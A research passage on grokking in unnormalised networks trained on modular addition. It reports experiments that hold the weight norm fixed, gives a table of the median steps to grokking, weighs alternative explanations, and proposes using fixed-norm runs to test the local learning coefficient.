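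In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five models of the same width had similar weight norms when they grokked, with a standard deviation of 14.5% of the mean. The paper interprets this as support for a threshold below which the general solution becomes accessible. Truong and colleagues found that the norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% between training sets of different sizes. They then tested the threshold by multiplying all the weights by a common factor after each training step to hold the norm at a fixed level. They used 16 seeds per level, and each run shared its initial weights, data and early training with a control run.

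| Fixed norm, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The models grokked at every level, so the norm had no threshold to cross. It affected how long grokking took, and over most of this range the time grew exponentially with the norm. At the highest level, a few seeds had not finished by step 30,000, and none had grokked before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier used a limit of 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevented grokking.

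Rescaling the weights once and then training normally was not enough to reveal the effect. The norm drifted back, and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control. After a null result from an intervention, it is therefore worth checking that the quantity stayed changed.

Fixing the norm could matter indirectly, because larger weights make each update smaller in relative terms, which is like lowering the learning rate. But the highest norm in the table is only 1.5 times the lowest, while the grokking time differs by a factor of 19. Changing the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm changed the grokking time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, so relative step size is unlikely to be the main explanation.

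Truong and colleagues are less convincing when they try to rule out ordinary regularisation. They concede that the faster grokking at low norms looks the same as the effect of stronger weight decay, but claim that no weight-decay setting reaches the high norms of 63 to 71 at which grokking was slow. They tested this only with weight decays of 1 and above, and in their own earlier measurements, runs with a weight decay of 0.3 had a norm of about 63 at grokking. It would be useful to check whether those runs were as slow as the ones held at 62.8. The work is also a recent preprint, and its main result does not hold for models with layer normalisation, where fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the grokking time by at most a factor of two.

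Still, for unnormalised networks on modular addition, this is better causal evidence than anyone has for the LLC. Cullen and colleagues come closest by varying the learning rate. Higher rates gave a lower peak LLC and less severe grokking, measured as the average gap between training and validation accuracy. But the learning rate could affect the peak LLC and grokking separately, and they rightly call the connection interpretive. They also set the severity score to zero for any run that ends below 95% validation accuracy, so a model that never generalises gets the same score as one that generalises at once.

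The weight norm can affect when a model groks without being a good marker of when it happens. In the runs with a fixed norm, the norm stays flat once the intervention starts, yet the test accuracy still jumps. These runs are well suited to testing the LLC, because the weight norm cannot explain anything that changes within them. A researcher could hold the norm at 1.15 times its usual value in ten seeds, which leaves a wait of roughly 13,000 steps, and estimate the LLC throughout. If the LLC stayed flat while the model generalised, its match with the test loss in ordinary runs probably came from the falling norm. If it still peaked and declined, and did so later in the seeds that grokked later, the LLC would be tracking generalisation in runs where the weight norm cannot.
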